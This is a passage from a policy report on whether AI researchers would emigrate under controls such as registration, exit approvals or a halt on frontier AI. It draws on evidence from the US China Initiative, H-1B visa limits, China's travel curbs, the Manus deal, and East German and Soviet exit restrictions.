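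Politics and visas rank lower as reasons to leave. Two-thirds of respondents cared about the political climate of a possible destination, though fewer did in Asia than in Europe. We don't know how many would have moved because of it. About a third of the people who had left the United States said immigration rules were extremely relevant.

The role of pay is less clear. Pay in Silicon Valley is often double or triple that at China's big technology firms, according to Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US*. That helps explain why so many researchers stay, but some evidently accept less money to go home. Aiken and colleagues asked about salary and access to unique resources, and neither was among the main differences they reported between stayers and leavers.

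Compute can't be ranked against the other factors, because the two surveys date from 2019, when a university group could still train models close to the best in the field. Frontier work now needs far more chips, so a good job presumably has to include access to them. The Princeton student's worry about cloud services fits that view, but the student is only one person and was repeating a rumour.

### If the work itself disappears

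These stay rates all date from a time when researchers could do the work they wanted in the country where they lived. If good work is the main reason they stay, the 87% mostly measures the attraction of American labs and universities. An employment restriction that barred people from frontier AI would take away much of what they had stayed for. The figure also counts someone who narrowly turned down a job in Beijing the same as someone who never thought of leaving.

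Stay rates are more informative about mild controls. The 87 put up with visa problems and suspicion while they could still do their work. A duty to register would be a similar burden, so it seems unlikely to drive many of them out on its own. Limits on travel could be worse for foreign-born researchers, because they would interfere with family life even if they didn't affect the work.

A ban would also change what work researchers could find abroad. Ten of the thirteen people who left Sheehan and Zhuang's group went to China, where they could continue in AI. If China joined the ban, researchers would have to look for frontier work elsewhere. The traditional alternatives, such as Britain, Canada, Singapore and South Korea, could help the ban a great deal by joining it or do it some damage by staying out.

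Family ties would keep some researchers inside the rules and draw others out. Of the researchers at US institutions in the 2019 NeurIPS sample, 31% had taken their first degree in the United States and 27% in China. About 42% had taken it elsewhere, including 11% in India and 11% in Europe. If only the United States and China took part, as many as two in five might have a home country outside the rules, where they would have relatives and usually the right to work. Moving would therefore be easier for them than for an American colleague.

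Past departures can provide a baseline. Three of the 100 researchers went somewhere other than China in six years, without any controls of the kind MIRI proposes. At that rate, a workforce of 5,000 would lose about 25 people a year to third countries. With only three cases, sampling error alone means the figure could be anywhere from about 10 to 70. Regulators would have to start counting departures well before the rules took effect to know whether the rules were causing people to leave.

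## Have immigration limits and security investigations driven researchers away?

Governments have often made life harder for foreign specialists without banning their work. In recent decades, the United States has investigated scientists with links to China and limited visas for skilled workers. Both policies were much milder than a halt on AI would be, but they let us compare how many people talked about leaving with how many left, and see which countries benefited.

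### Fear among Chinese-American scientists

In 2018 the US Department of Justice launched the China Initiative to counter Chinese economic espionage. Prosecutors mostly ended up pursuing university scientists of Chinese origin, often for failing to disclose links with Chinese institutions on grant applications. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022) counts about 150 academics under open investigation and two dozen who faced criminal charges. One of those charged was Gang Chen, a former head of mechanical engineering at MIT. After his arrest in January 2021, his lab closed and his research group dispersed. Prosecutors dropped all the charges a year later, and the department stopped using the name "China Initiative" soon afterwards.

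Between December 2021 and March 2022, Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 researchers of Chinese origin at US universities. Seventy-two percent did not feel safe as academic researchers, 42% were afraid of doing research, and 61% had thought about leaving the country. Junior staff and holders of federal grants were the most likely to have considered leaving. But 89% said they wanted to contribute to American leadership in science and technology.

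These figures are probably too high. The survey could not draw a random sample because no national list of such scientists exists, and it was conducted for the Asian American Scholar Forum, a group founded in response to Chen's arrest. Xie and colleagues warn that the choice of respondents and the pressure to give expected answers would exaggerate the harm. Respondents also had reasons besides the investigations to feel unwelcome, since 83% had been insulted outside work in the previous year.

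In the survey by Xie and colleagues, 45% of respondents with experience of federal grants wanted to avoid applying for more. Of those, 84% said they feared legal liability for mistakes in forms and disclosures. This matters for any plan to register AI researchers, because a duty to report one's work and employer might be a light burden for most people but would feel much heavier if an error on the form could lead to an arrest.

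### How many left

Xie and colleagues measured actual moves by searching a database of scientific papers for people with Chinese surnames who first published from a US address and later from one in China.

| Year | Moves to China, engineering and computer science | Moves to China, all fields |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 77 | 370 |
| 2014 | 138 | 691 |
| 2018 | 196 | 1,062 |
| 2021 | 298 | 1,490 |

Moves to China nearly tripled between 2010 and 2018. The initiative could have had little effect on that increase, because a move enters the data only when the scientist publishes from the new address. After 2018, the number of moves grew by more people each year, but the growth rate across all fields fell slightly, from about 14% a year to 12%.

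In engineering and computer science, which includes AI, annual growth in the number of people moving rose from about 12% to 15%. If the earlier percentage growth had continued, about 278 people in those fields would have moved in 2021, 20 fewer than did. If the number had instead kept rising by 15 people a year, nearly 60 fewer would have moved than did. So the initiative's apparent effect on this group is between small and moderate, depending on how the old trend is extended.

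The version of the study published in *PNAS* in 2023, which counts moves to all countries, suggests a sharper change. *Reverse Brain Drain?*, a brief from the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions (SCCEI), reports the study's finding that departures rose from 900 in 2010 to 2,621 in 2021, including a 75% increase after the initiative began. If that increase is measured from 2018, departures grew about 7% a year before the initiative and about 20% a year after it. Two-thirds of the people who left in 2021 went to mainland China or Hong Kong, up from 48% in 2010, and the other 865 or so went elsewhere.

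Neither version compares these scientists with a group that the initiative did not affect, and other things changed in those years, including the start of the pandemic and a rise in China's research spending. A study reported in the magazine Physics World followed a different group, researchers who had first published in China, moved abroad and then returned. In 2017, before the initiative existed, more than 4,500 of them returned from the United States, roughly double the number in 2010.

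Individual cases are just as hard to interpret. The computer scientist Song-Chun Zhu announced in 2019 that he would leave the University of California, Los Angeles, for China, and an article thanking Donald Trump for sending him back circulated widely on Chinese social media. But CSET's *Gao Huajian and the China Talent Returnee Question* describes prominent returnees whose ties to China were much older than the investigations. Duan Luming, a quantum physicist, resigned his chair at the University of Michigan in 2018 for a post at Tsinghua University, where he had helped to establish a research centre in 2010 and had held a professorship since 2011.

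Statistics on those who remain can mislead too. *Recent insights into the impact of geopolitical tensions* (2024) finds that about half of the 1,078 computer science professors of Chinese descent it studied in the United States had joined the faculty since 2018, and treats this as a sign that older colleagues have left. The same data show the group growing by around 10% a year. At that rate a group doubles in a little over seven years, so about half of its members would be recent arrivals even if nobody had ever left.

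Xie and colleagues describe the number who returned to China as very small relative to all Chinese-American scientists and engineers, and 87 of the 100 AI researchers in Carnegie's sample stayed through the whole period. The 61% who had thought about leaving would therefore have been far too high as a forecast of departures. That figure reflects the mood of the time, and perhaps indicates who might leave if things got worse.

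The few who leave may include some of the best researchers. A later SCCEI brief, which covers elite journals in chemistry, physics and the life sciences, reports that between 2003 and 2022 the stronger half of Chinese scientists in the United States became about 3 percentage points more likely to return, relative to the weaker half. But chemists account for nearly all of that change, and the journals did not include computer science. Times Higher Education counted more than a dozen very high-profile Chinese scientists who left the United States for top jobs in China in roughly the first eight months of 2026.

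### Students who went to Britain or Canada instead

The best evidence on cause concerns younger people. *Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) uses online CVs to compare ethnically Chinese science students with other science students before and after 2016, when relations between the United States and China began to sour. Anything that made American universities less attractive to everyone would affect both groups, so the difference in how the groups changed roughly measures the effect of the tension.

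After 2016, the ethnically Chinese students became 3.5 percentage points less likely to begin a doctorate in the United States, a fall of 15%. That works out at around 5,760 Chinese students who did not start American doctorates between 2016 and 2019. The ethnically Chinese students who earned an American degree became 3.6 percentage points less likely to take their first job in the United States, a fall of 4%.

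Few of them seem to have stayed in China as a result. Flynn and colleagues found no increase in enrolment at Chinese universities. Enrolment in other English-speaking countries rose by 2.2 points, enough to account for more than half of the students America lost. The share of graduates taking first jobs in those countries also rose, but only by 0.85 points, and it isn't clear where the rest went.

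People already settled in the United States reacted less. Students whose previous degree was American showed no significant change in where they chose to do a doctorate, while the fall among those with no American degree was 3.7 points. Graduates of the best universities reacted most, with a fall of 5.8 points. Students of Chinese descent who had studied outside China also stayed away, though none of the policies formally barred them. A regime that appeared to single out one nationality could well have the same effect. Under the MIRI draft, for example, American officials would interview Chinese scientists, and how those officials behaved might affect people the rules did not cover.

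When students choose Toronto over Boston, their choice suggests where researchers would look, although the students are not fleeing. If China and the United States both joined a regime of controls, researchers who already work in English might turn first to Britain, Canada or Australia.

Other scientists stayed but did less. Flynn and colleagues estimate that ethnically Chinese researchers in the United States published 2 to 6% less after 2016 than comparable colleagues, and that the rate at which they stopped publishing rose by 7%. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research, ran its own inquiries into foreign ties. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* includes interviews with twelve scientists, most of them with links to China, who were reluctant to start or continue projects with Chinese institutions. This sort of withdrawal might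 be welcome under rules meant to reduce frontier AI research, but it would be a loss if frightened researchers also gave up safety research or other work that the rules allowed.

### When the job moves too

Restrictions can also lead employers to hire abroad. The H-1B visa is the main route by which American companies hire skilled foreigners. Congress caps the number of new H-1B visas for private firms, and that cap fell in 2004. *How Do Restrictions on High-Skilled Immigration Affect Offshoring?* (Glennon, 2019) examines whether multinationals then hired the same kind of worker abroad.

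A firm must file a labour application before it can petition for a visa, and only cost limits how many it files. Glennon could therefore measure how many workers each firm wanted as well as how many visas it received. She first compared firms that relied heavily on the visas with other firms after the cap fell. She then used the years when so many firms applied that the government held a lottery. Because the lottery was random, any difference in firms' later hiring abroad was probably due to the lost visas.

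Both methods showed that firms that could not get visas hired more people at their existing foreign offices and opened offices in new countries. Most of the growth was in China, India and Canada, and the effect was strongest in firms that did a lot of research or sold services that staff could provide remotely. NBER's *Restricting Visas for Skilled Workers Leads to Offshoring* (2020) reports that after 2004, firms that depended on skilled foreigners increased employment at their foreign affiliates by 27% more than less dependent firms did.

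In the 2020 version of the paper, Glennon estimates that a multinational hires 0.4 people abroad for every visa it is refused, and that the most globalised companies hire 0.9. The person hired in Vancouver or Bangalore may not be the one who was refused a visa, but the firm still fills the position abroad, so the colleagues, salary and equipment that go with it are there too.

In the simple model of a researcher's choice, she moves only if she gets a good enough outside offer. Here her own employer makes the offer and may let her keep the same manager and project, so leaving is much easier than if she had to find a new lab in an unfamiliar country. Companies that already operated abroad replaced the most workers who were refused visas, and the biggest AI companies have research offices in several countries.

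The MIRI draft would block much of this, because an American company could not lawfully move its frontier lab to an outside state. Moving might still work for research just inside the limits, or for a company already headquartered in an outside state. The H-1B evidence is a stronger warning about partial controls. If a government restricted researchers but left their employers free to open labs abroad, we should expect a fair number of those employers to do so.

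### The $100,000 fee and the fall in arrivals

In September 2025 President Trump imposed a far less targeted limit, a $100,000 payment for certain new H-1B workers. Employers otherwise pay between $2,000 and $5,000, according to Gulf News' *Trump extends $100,000 H-1B fee order* (2026). The order mainly affected people hired from abroad, and generally exempted standard renewals and foreign students already in the United States. An AI lab could therefore hire a Chinese student graduating from Stanford without paying the $100,000, but would normally have to pay it for a graduate still in Beijing.

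Nobody currently has to pay the $100,000 H-1B fee. A federal court in Massachusetts struck it down in June 2026, and a court in California also blocked it on 30 September, according to National Law Review's *Federal Court Issues New Order Blocking Agency Implementation of $100,000 H-1B Fee* (2026). The president has extended the order imposing the fee to September 2027, and the government is appealing against the Massachusetts ruling. His administration has also proposed a separate fee of $103,265, which would apply to many applicants already in the country.

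After the fee was introduced, H-1B registrations by the largest IT outsourcing firms fell by 92% and requests to process visas at consulates abroad fell by nearly 97%, according to White House figures reported in Hindustan Times' *Trump extends $100,000 H-1B fee for another year despite ongoing legal battle* (2026). These figures don't measure how many jobs moved abroad, and outsourcing firms employ few people who could build a frontier model. A new rule that favours better-paid applicants in the visa lottery also reduced registrations, so the fee doesn't explain the whole drop. Alphabet, Google's parent company, has taken steps to expand in India since the rules changed, which is what we would expect from Glennon's results.

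Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that the flow of AI researchers and developers into the United States has dropped by 89% since 2017, and by 80% in the last year alone. For every 100 who came in 2017, about 55 came in the year before the latest count and 11 in the latest, so roughly half of the fall happened in a single year. The fee can explain only a little of it, since the order dates from September 2025 and the report came out in spring 2026.

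Arrivals have dropped, but Fortune (2026) notes that more AI researchers still enter the United States than leave it. The effect of the drop builds up slowly, as fewer students now means fewer professors and engineers later. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society told Times Higher Education that this loss "may ultimately be larger than the departures".

We also don't know where the missing arrivals are. AI specialists were still leaving India, which had the largest net outflow in 2025 of any country in the same index, according to ThePrint, an Indian news site. Canada, a traditional alternative to the United States, also had a net outflow, less than half the size of India's.

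### Countries that recruit

Several governments have tried to benefit from American restrictions. In October 2025, China introduced a K visa for young foreigners with science and technology degrees, who can apply without an employer to sponsor them. The European Union promised €500 million for 2025 to 2027 to attract researchers, and Britain set up a £54 million fund intended to bring in 60 to 80 people. The British scheme is so small that it could matter to controls on AI researchers only if it recruited some of the few people who can lead frontier work.

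China's Young Thousand Talents programme, which began in 2010, offers income subsidies and research grants to scientists under 40 who work abroad. According to Physics World's *Participants of China's Young Thousand Talents programme see productivity boost*, the programme brought high-calibre Chinese scientists home but attracted very few foreigners. Money seems to work best on people who already have a reason to go, such as family or a language they speak. However, China's appeal may be widening. In *Overseas scholars drawn to China's scientific clout, funding* (Teng, 2026), academics said the country was becoming popular even with people its government had not tried to recruit, especially those early in their careers.

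Companies recruit too, and they may matter more in AI. ByteDance, Ant Group and the video platform Kuaishou all had booths at the NeurIPS conference in San Diego in 2025. Nikkei Asia also reported that Yao Shunyu, a top researcher at OpenAI, had moved to Tencent as its chief AI scientist. A regime that included China would presumably end this competition for frontier work, and some of the demand for researchers might shift to countries such as the United Arab Emirates. *Global brain drain and gain in high-potential student mobility* (Prama, Danforth and Dodds, 2026) uses LinkedIn data to estimate where graduates of ranked universities go when they move abroad. It estimates that 5.2% go to the Emirates, not far behind the 7.9% who go to Britain and the 6.8% who go to Canada. Those graduates come from every field, so the figure shows how open the country is to skilled foreigners but not whether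 it could attract top AI researchers.

### Qian Xuesen

The best-known warning against driving a scientist away is the Cold War case of Qian Xuesen, who moved from China to the United States in 1935. He became a leading rocket scientist at the California Institute of Technology and helped found its Jet Propulsion Laboratory. He applied for American citizenship in 1949, but the next year the government revoked his security clearance over alleged Communist ties. This shut him out of much of his research, and he decided to go back to China.

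American officials then refused to let him leave the country, because he knew too much about their rockets. They detained him briefly and restricted his movements for five years. He left in 1955, while the two governments were negotiating over Americans held in China. By the end of 1956 he was running the institute at the centre of China's new missile programme. China launched a missile with a live nuclear warhead ten years later.

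Qian's departure looks like flight in the strict sense, because he had applied for citizenship and presumably meant to stay until the restriction on his work gave him a reason to leave. Holding him for five years made his knowledge of American rockets less current but did not reduce his ability to train engineers and organise a large project, which China needed most. A frontier AI researcher barred from her field and then kept in the country might be equally useful to an outside state several years later.

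But Qian had a lot of help. China made missiles a national priority, and the Soviet Union supplied rockets to copy and advisers to explain them. Other Chinese scientists trained abroad also worked on the programme, and it would probably have succeeded without him, though perhaps later. An AI researcher who moved to a state with few chips and few colleagues would be in a much weaker position.

We also can't tell from Qian's story how often such things happen. We know about him because he became so important. Many other scientists in America lost their clearances in those years, and to estimate the odds we would need to know how many of them stayed and found other work.

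## What happens when a state requires permission to leave?

American officials kept Qian Xuesen in the country with orders that applied only to him. Exit approval is broader: a standing rule that certain people must get official permission before they travel abroad. China has begun to apply it to AI specialists at private companies. This is the closest current policy to the travel limits a regime might adopt, although China's main aim is to keep its technology and catch up with the United States rather than to slow AI down.

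### China's exit approvals

For years China has restricted foreign travel by prominent university researchers, nuclear scientists and executives of state firms. Private AI companies were affected later. HK01's *中美AI競賽｜人才「保衛戰」燒向家人？*, an article on China's efforts to keep AI talent, cites a Wall Street Journal report from the end of February 2025 that officials had advised some leading AI executives and researchers to avoid the United States and its allies. They did not have to ask permission to travel. The officials feared that travellers would reveal how far Chinese AI had progressed, or that a foreign government would detain them as bargaining chips.

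China extended its travel curbs to AI staff at private companies in early 2026. The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, a Bloomberg report from May, describes a list of founders, researchers and executives at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek who need approval before any trip abroad. Officials choose them for their importance to the country, whatever their rank or employer. Etnet's *【ＡＩ】彭博：中國升級頂尖AI人才海外出行限制，配偶子女也受限* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report of 28 September that the spouses and children of certain executives now need approval too, even for a short trip, and that officials plan to add more names to the list.

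Both reports rely on unnamed sources, and the industry ministry did not respond to Bloomberg's questions about either. We don't know how many people are on the list, how often officials refuse, or whether the family rule applies to everyone on it. Some details differ between accounts. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* says researchers hand their passports to their employers, whereas Bloomberg's May report describes that practice only at state-owned firms.

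The public part of the system is a regulation from the State Council, China's cabinet, in force since 15 September 2026. According to Sinocism's translation, *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), Article 4 allows the commerce ministry and other departments to stop a citizen from leaving if she has broken rules on export control or technology transfer in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. Bans on the article's two other grounds last six months to three years, but bans on this ground have no stated limit. Article 6 requires officials to give written reasons and explain how to seek redress. They need not do so if it could affect national security or a criminal investigation, so a researcher might not learn of her ban until she reaches the airport.

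This regulation punishes people who have broken a rule, so it does not explain a list of people chosen for their importance. CISTEC, a Japanese export-control body, takes a broader view in its note *出入国管理に関する国務院の規定* (2026). It sees a clear legal basis for exit bans wherever national security may be at risk, even if nobody has broken an export rule. Article 4 doesn't go that far, but the parent law of 2013 already let departments stop people from leaving if they might endanger national security. Chong Ja Ian of the National University of Singapore told AFP that outsiders will learn how China uses its "wide remit" only from actual cases (The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026)). The campaign group Human Rights in China (HRIC, 2026) objects to another part of Article 4, which lets officials bar people from leaving because of what they did abroad.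 No court hears the case, and the traveller finds out only after coming home.

Article 4 will also affect more people as China controls more technologies. In October 2026 the Commerce Ministry proposed adding 23 AI technologies to its export-control list, including large language models, agents and chip designs, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*. The proposal was still a draft in November. If the ministry adopts it, an engineer who sends source code for a listed technology to a colleague in Singapore could lose the right to travel.

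The regulation is officially meant to protect China's sovereignty, security and development interests. The ministry said the export list would help keep AI under human control, but none of the travel measures limits what researchers may build inside China. Researchers subject to those measures can still do frontier work for good pay. They could not do so under a halt, so we may learn little from China's experience about how researchers would respond to one.

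### Why include the family?

Bloomberg's sources gave no reason for extending the rule to families, but the extension gives a researcher who travels alone on an approved trip a reason to come back. If her husband and children could leave freely, they might move abroad first and wait for her.

China scholar Rush Doshi of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, was shocked by the change and said it was the first time he knew of that the limits had been extended to relatives. HK01 reports that families of nuclear scientists and some academics had faced similar ones before. If so, the new part is applying the practice to private companies.

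Family ties already keep many Chinese engineers at home. In 2024 Microsoft offered 1,000 of its top engineers in China a transfer to the United States or three other Western countries, and about a third accepted, according to a Reuters investigation summarised by HK01. Many senior engineers instead left Microsoft for Chinese universities and companies, where they could do advanced research and stay near their families. A third is still far more than the roughly 2% a year who left the United States in Sheehan and Zhuang's sample. The Microsoft engineers had a guaranteed job and an employer to arrange the move, and they were losing access to advanced technology in China. Under those conditions, requiring permission to leave may stop many people who would otherwise go.

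### Manus

The case of Manus tested whether a company could move out of China's reach. Manus makes an AI agent, a program that does tasks such as browsing the web and writing reports. Its parent company, Butterfly Effect, began in China in 2022 and had offices in Beijing and Wuhan. In the summer of 2025 it rebranded Manus as a Singapore company and laid off staff in China, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). Key employees moved with the company.

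Meta bought Manus on 29 December 2025 for about $2 billion. Chinese regulators investigated, and in March 2026 the authorities reportedly barred two of the founders from leaving China. The Financial Times broke the story of the exit ban, which is less certain than the events that followed. On 27 April China's economic planning agency banned the purchase and told the companies to reverse it, without publishing a detailed explanation. The Straits Times' *Meta starts unwinding Manus deal by splitting operations, data* reports that Meta cut Manus off from its internal systems in June while the founders discussed raising about $1 billion towards a buyback. Manus resumed independent operations on 1 September with all three founders still in charge, according to Key4biz's *Meta, la startup AI Manus torna indipendente dopo il blocco dell’acquisizione*.

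Beijing was able to undo a sale between a Singapore company and an American one after the buyer had paid, because key people still had ties to China and two of them were apparently in the country when Beijing wanted them there. A founder who had cut all ties and stayed away would have been much harder to reach.

The order had a narrower effect on the people who had already left. It took Manus away from Meta, but most employees were in Singapore before the ban, and the order did not require them to go home. Other Chinese founders could conclude that a company that moves abroad may not be safe from Beijing, and that anyone who wants to leave should go sooner, take the whole family and avoid coming back to visit.

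### Are engineers leaving earlier?

Bloomberg predicted in May that engineers with global ambitions might have to choose between staying in China and going abroad earlier in their careers. This is plausible because officials add researchers to the list once they become important, and many of China's leading AI engineers became prominent only after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. A researcher may have a few years when she is good enough for a foreign employer but not yet important enough to need permission.

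No published data yet show that this is happening. The Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, by Damien Ma and Binyi Yang (September 2026), has the best recent count. It covers researchers with papers at the 2025 NeurIPS conference whose full education Ma and Yang could trace. Of the 5,903 with a first degree from China, 68.7% worked in China, according to Segye Ilbo's *최상위 AI 인재들, 美보다 中 많이 선택…韓 4위 부상*, in line with the rise since 2022 that The Economist found. But these researchers submitted their papers in spring 2025, about a year before anyone reported compulsory exit approval at private firms, so exit approval can't have caused the increase, and the study couldn't have detected a rush to leave in response.

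Press coverage of the study also mentions a net outflow of 1,729 researchers from China "last year", but that figure doesn't show how many left that year. If 68.7% of the 5,903 worked in China, 1,847 worked elsewhere, which is exactly the reported outflow. The net figure subtracts 118 people who had studied elsewhere and worked in China. The outflow therefore includes everyone in the sample with a Chinese first degree and a job abroad, even someone who left in 2005.

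Early departure would probably show up first among students. If the prediction is right, more Chinese graduates in AI should start doctorates or first jobs abroad from 2026, compared with graduates in fields the list doesn't cover. American visa limits could hide the change, because some who want to leave China may have trouble entering another country.

Exit approval may also discourage people from coming back. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, that China had been very good at bringing talent home but that these might now be "one way journeys". Someone with a job in California and parents in Shanghai has to consider that if she takes a job in China and does well, she may need permission to leave. The number of returnees had been rising before the new rules, so a fall would be fairly easy to notice,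 though it too would take a year or two to appear in conference data.

### Taiwan and South Korea

Two democracies also watch the travel of people who know valuable technology, but their rules are narrower. In 2022 Taiwan amended the law on its relations with mainland China. People who work on "national core key technologies" with government funding above a set level need approval from a review committee before they visit the mainland, and this requirement continues for three years after they leave the job. The fine for going without approval is NT$2 million to NT$10 million, roughly $60,000 to $320,000. The first list of technologies, published in December 2023, had 22 entries in fields such as defence, space, agriculture and semiconductors.

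A Taiwanese chip engineer under this rule can fly to California without asking permission. If her employer pays for all its own research, the rule doesn't apply to her. The law is meant to stop know-how from reaching one rival government, and a researcher who wants to emigrate can still go to most of the world. The law is therefore a poor test of whether exit limits cause flight, but it is a useful model of a milder control, in which a regime could require approval only for trips to states outside the regime with suspected ASI programmes.

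South Korea relies more on contracts and records. A law in force since August 2022 covers "national advanced strategic technologies", which at first meant mainly semiconductors, displays and batteries. A company that holds such a technology can ask the government to designate key specialists, and can sign contracts with them that limit later work for foreign competitors. If it fears a leak, it can also ask for their entry and exit records. The specialists don't need a permit to leave the country, though the justice minister can ban a suspect in any kind of criminal investigation from leaving.

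Such travel records resemble the "whereabouts" monitoring in MIRI's earlier treaty text. There is little information on how Taiwan or South Korea has used its travel rules. Without figures on refusals in Taiwan or requests for records in South Korea, nobody can say whether the rules have changed where people work.

### East Germany before and after the Wall

The evidence on exit limits that lasted decades comes from the Cold War. About 2.7 million people, around a seventh of East Germany's population, moved to West Germany between 1949 and August 1961. West German authorities registered the arrivals, so we can see how the numbers changed as the East tightened its rules.

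| Year | Arrivals registered in the West | What had changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1952 | 182,000 | In May the East closed the main border but left Berlin open |
| 1953 | 331,000 | Soviet troops put down an uprising in June |
| 1957 | 262,000 | In December the East made leaving without permission a crime, with up to three years in prison |
| 1959 | 144,000 | Second full year of the new penalty |
| 1960 | 199,000 | The East forced farmers into collectives |
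| 1962 | 21,000 | First full year of the Berlin Wall |
| 1989 | 344,000 | Hungary opened its border, and the Wall opened in November |

East Germany's exit limits worked when guards could physically stop people. After the Berlin Wall went up, arrivals in West Germany fell by about 90% from their 1960 level. Earlier measures did much less. More people left in 1953, the first full year after East Germany closed its long border with West Germany, than in any other year before the Wall, because they could still take a train to East Berlin and cross into the western half of the city. The threat of prison may have helped to cut departures after 1957, but living standards were also improving, and 144,000 people still left in 1959. At least 140 people died at the Berlin Wall, and guarding the border took thousands of armed men.

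A modern state can enforce an exit list more cheaply, because most people leave through airports where officers check passports against a database. But it would still need its neighbours' help to stop researchers from leaving through other countries. If one participating state required exit approval and another didn't, a researcher could take an approved trip to the second and fly on from there.

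The rush out of East Germany before the Berlin Wall went up is good evidence that people leave when they expect to lose the chance. About 19,000 people arrived in the West in June 1961. On 15 June the East German leader, Walter Ulbricht, said that nobody intended to build a wall, which made many people suspect the opposite. About 30,000 arrived in July. Food shortages and the wider crisis over Berlin also pushed people out that summer, so fear of a closed border doesn't explain the whole increase.

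Young and skilled people left in disproportionate numbers over the longer period. Around half of those who left were under 25. Between 1954 and 1961 the East lost about 17,000 engineers and technicians, 3,400 doctors and 750 university teachers. The government's later travel policy was selective in the same way as China's list. From 1964 the government let pensioners visit the West, since it lost little if they stayed, but specialists who went to conferences usually had to leave their families behind.

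East Germans had an unusually good destination. West Germany shared their language, treated them as citizens and had plenty of jobs. AI researchers who fled a halt would be as welcome only if an outside state wanted them, and many would need a visa. East Germany's emigration figures are therefore much too high to use as a forecast for AI. Its experience is more useful for predicting timing, because people reacted within weeks to a change they only suspected.

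### Soviet exit visas

The Soviet Union kept almost everyone in for decades by requiring an exit visa. Among Jews, the largest group officially allowed to emigrate, the number who left rose and fell with government policy. About 51,000 left in 1979, when the government wanted better relations with the West. Fewer than 1,000 left in 1986. In 1990, after the government had relaxed the rules, more than 180,000 left. Many had wanted to leave all along, and the limits had only delayed them.

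Scientists often waited longest, because Soviet officials could refuse anyone who had known state secrets. Alexander Lerner, a leading specialist in control systems, applied to emigrate in 1971, lost his job, and was not allowed to leave until 1988. By then his secrets were worth little, but the Soviet Union had lost seventeen years of his work. A government trying to stop a field of research might accept that loss, but it would still have to support and watch a growing number of bored and resentful experts.

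A refusal could also lead someone to emigrate who had not planned to. In 1977 Sergei Polikanov, a prize-winning Soviet nuclear physicist, was due to work at CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, but officials would not let his wife and daughter join him. He protested in public and joined a human rights group, the Communist Party expelled him, and in 1978 he emigrated. This is only one case, and it comes from a group of people willing to protest. But China has reportedly extended the same kind of rule to the families of AI researchers.

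Some people avoided the controls by choosing different careers. Soviet citizens who hoped to emigrate had good reason to turn down jobs that required a security clearance, since the state could keep them in the country until middle age because of a secret they learned at 25. If AI researchers did the same under a halt, fewer would enter the restricted fields, which would serve the halt's purpose. But they might also avoid controlled safety research because it would put them on the list, and that would be a drawback.

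When the limits ended, specialists left in large numbers. The economists George Borjas and Kirk Doran estimated in 2012 that more than 1,000 Soviet mathematicians, nearly a tenth of the total, moved abroad after the collapse, about a third of them to the United States. We can't assume that the exit visa had held all of them back, because salaries in Russia had collapsed too, which also raised the well-known worry about unpaid weapons scientists. About nine in ten mathematicians stayed, more than one might expect of people who had lost both their restrictions and most of their income.

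For AI, delaying departures might be enough if the regime needed only a few years to put something else in place. A halt meant to last decades would need exit limits for just as long, and any government that relaxed them would have to expect several years' worth of departures at once.

### The right to leave

Exit limits also conflict with a basic human right. Article 12 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 UN treaty, gives everyone the freedom to leave any country, including their own. A state may limit this freedom only by law and only where necessary to protect national security, public order, public health or morals, or other people's rights. The United States ratified the covenant in 1992. China signed it in 1998 but has not ratified it.

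The security exception is narrower than its wording suggests. The UN Human Rights Committee, which interprets the covenant, said in 1999 that any restriction must be proportionate and the least intrusive that would work. It said that barring someone from leaving merely for holding state secrets would fail this test. The European Court of Human Rights reasoned similarly in *Bartik v. Russia* (2006). Russia had refused a passport to a former employee of a rocket design company who wanted to visit his sick father in Germany. The court found that the ban did little to protect secrets, because he could have passed them on without going abroad.

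An exit ban on AI researchers would face the same objection if its purpose was to keep algorithms secret, because a file can cross a border more easily than a person. The objection is weaker if the purpose is to stop a researcher from running an outside project, training its staff and solving problems as they arise. A researcher could do some of this by video, but probably less than in person, and less well.

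A government could also argue that preventing extinction is a stronger reason than protecting a rocket design. It would still need to explain why limits on chips and a do-not-assist duty were not enough, and why this particular person had to stay. A ban on leaving might meet that standard for someone with a signed contract at a prohibited project, but almost certainly not for everyone who had ever worked on a restricted topic, including the farm-software engineer.

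An exit ban in one member state would also conflict with the MIRI draft's protections for whistleblowers. A researcher in Hangzhou who needed official permission to travel would have to request it from the government she meant to accuse, and under the reported family rule, her husband and children might need permission too. If China joined, the drafters would need to decide whether it could keep its existing exit approvals.

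### Could an open society do the same?

Alexander Yen, a doctoral student at Oxford, writes in *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, that it is "unthinkable" that Western governments would restrict researchers as much as China has. He argues that the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia became centres of science partly because talented people could come, work and leave. He would rather governments compete for these people with research money. But he would also let governments ask for something in return from people whose training or work they fund, such as a cooling-off period, repayment or reports on later jobs.

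The United States has restricted individuals' travel before, so exit controls on AI researchers seem possible there. It kept Qian in the country, and in 1981 its Supreme Court let the government revoke the passport of Philip Agee, a former CIA officer who had exposed American agents. Many Americans with security clearances agreed when they took the job to report private trips abroad in advance, and some need approval. A government that moved frontier AI research into cleared facilities could impose the same condition on researchers there without banning the whole profession from leaving. Researchers would then have to decide whether to accept the condition before they joined.

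Even repayment can backfire when a government imposes it on people who never agreed to it. In 1972 the Soviet Union began charging emigrants for their higher education, often several years' salary. The charge caused outrage in the United States, where Congress was considering a trade deal, and the Soviet government stopped collecting it the following year. A repayment clause that students read before accepting a scholarship would be easier to defend.

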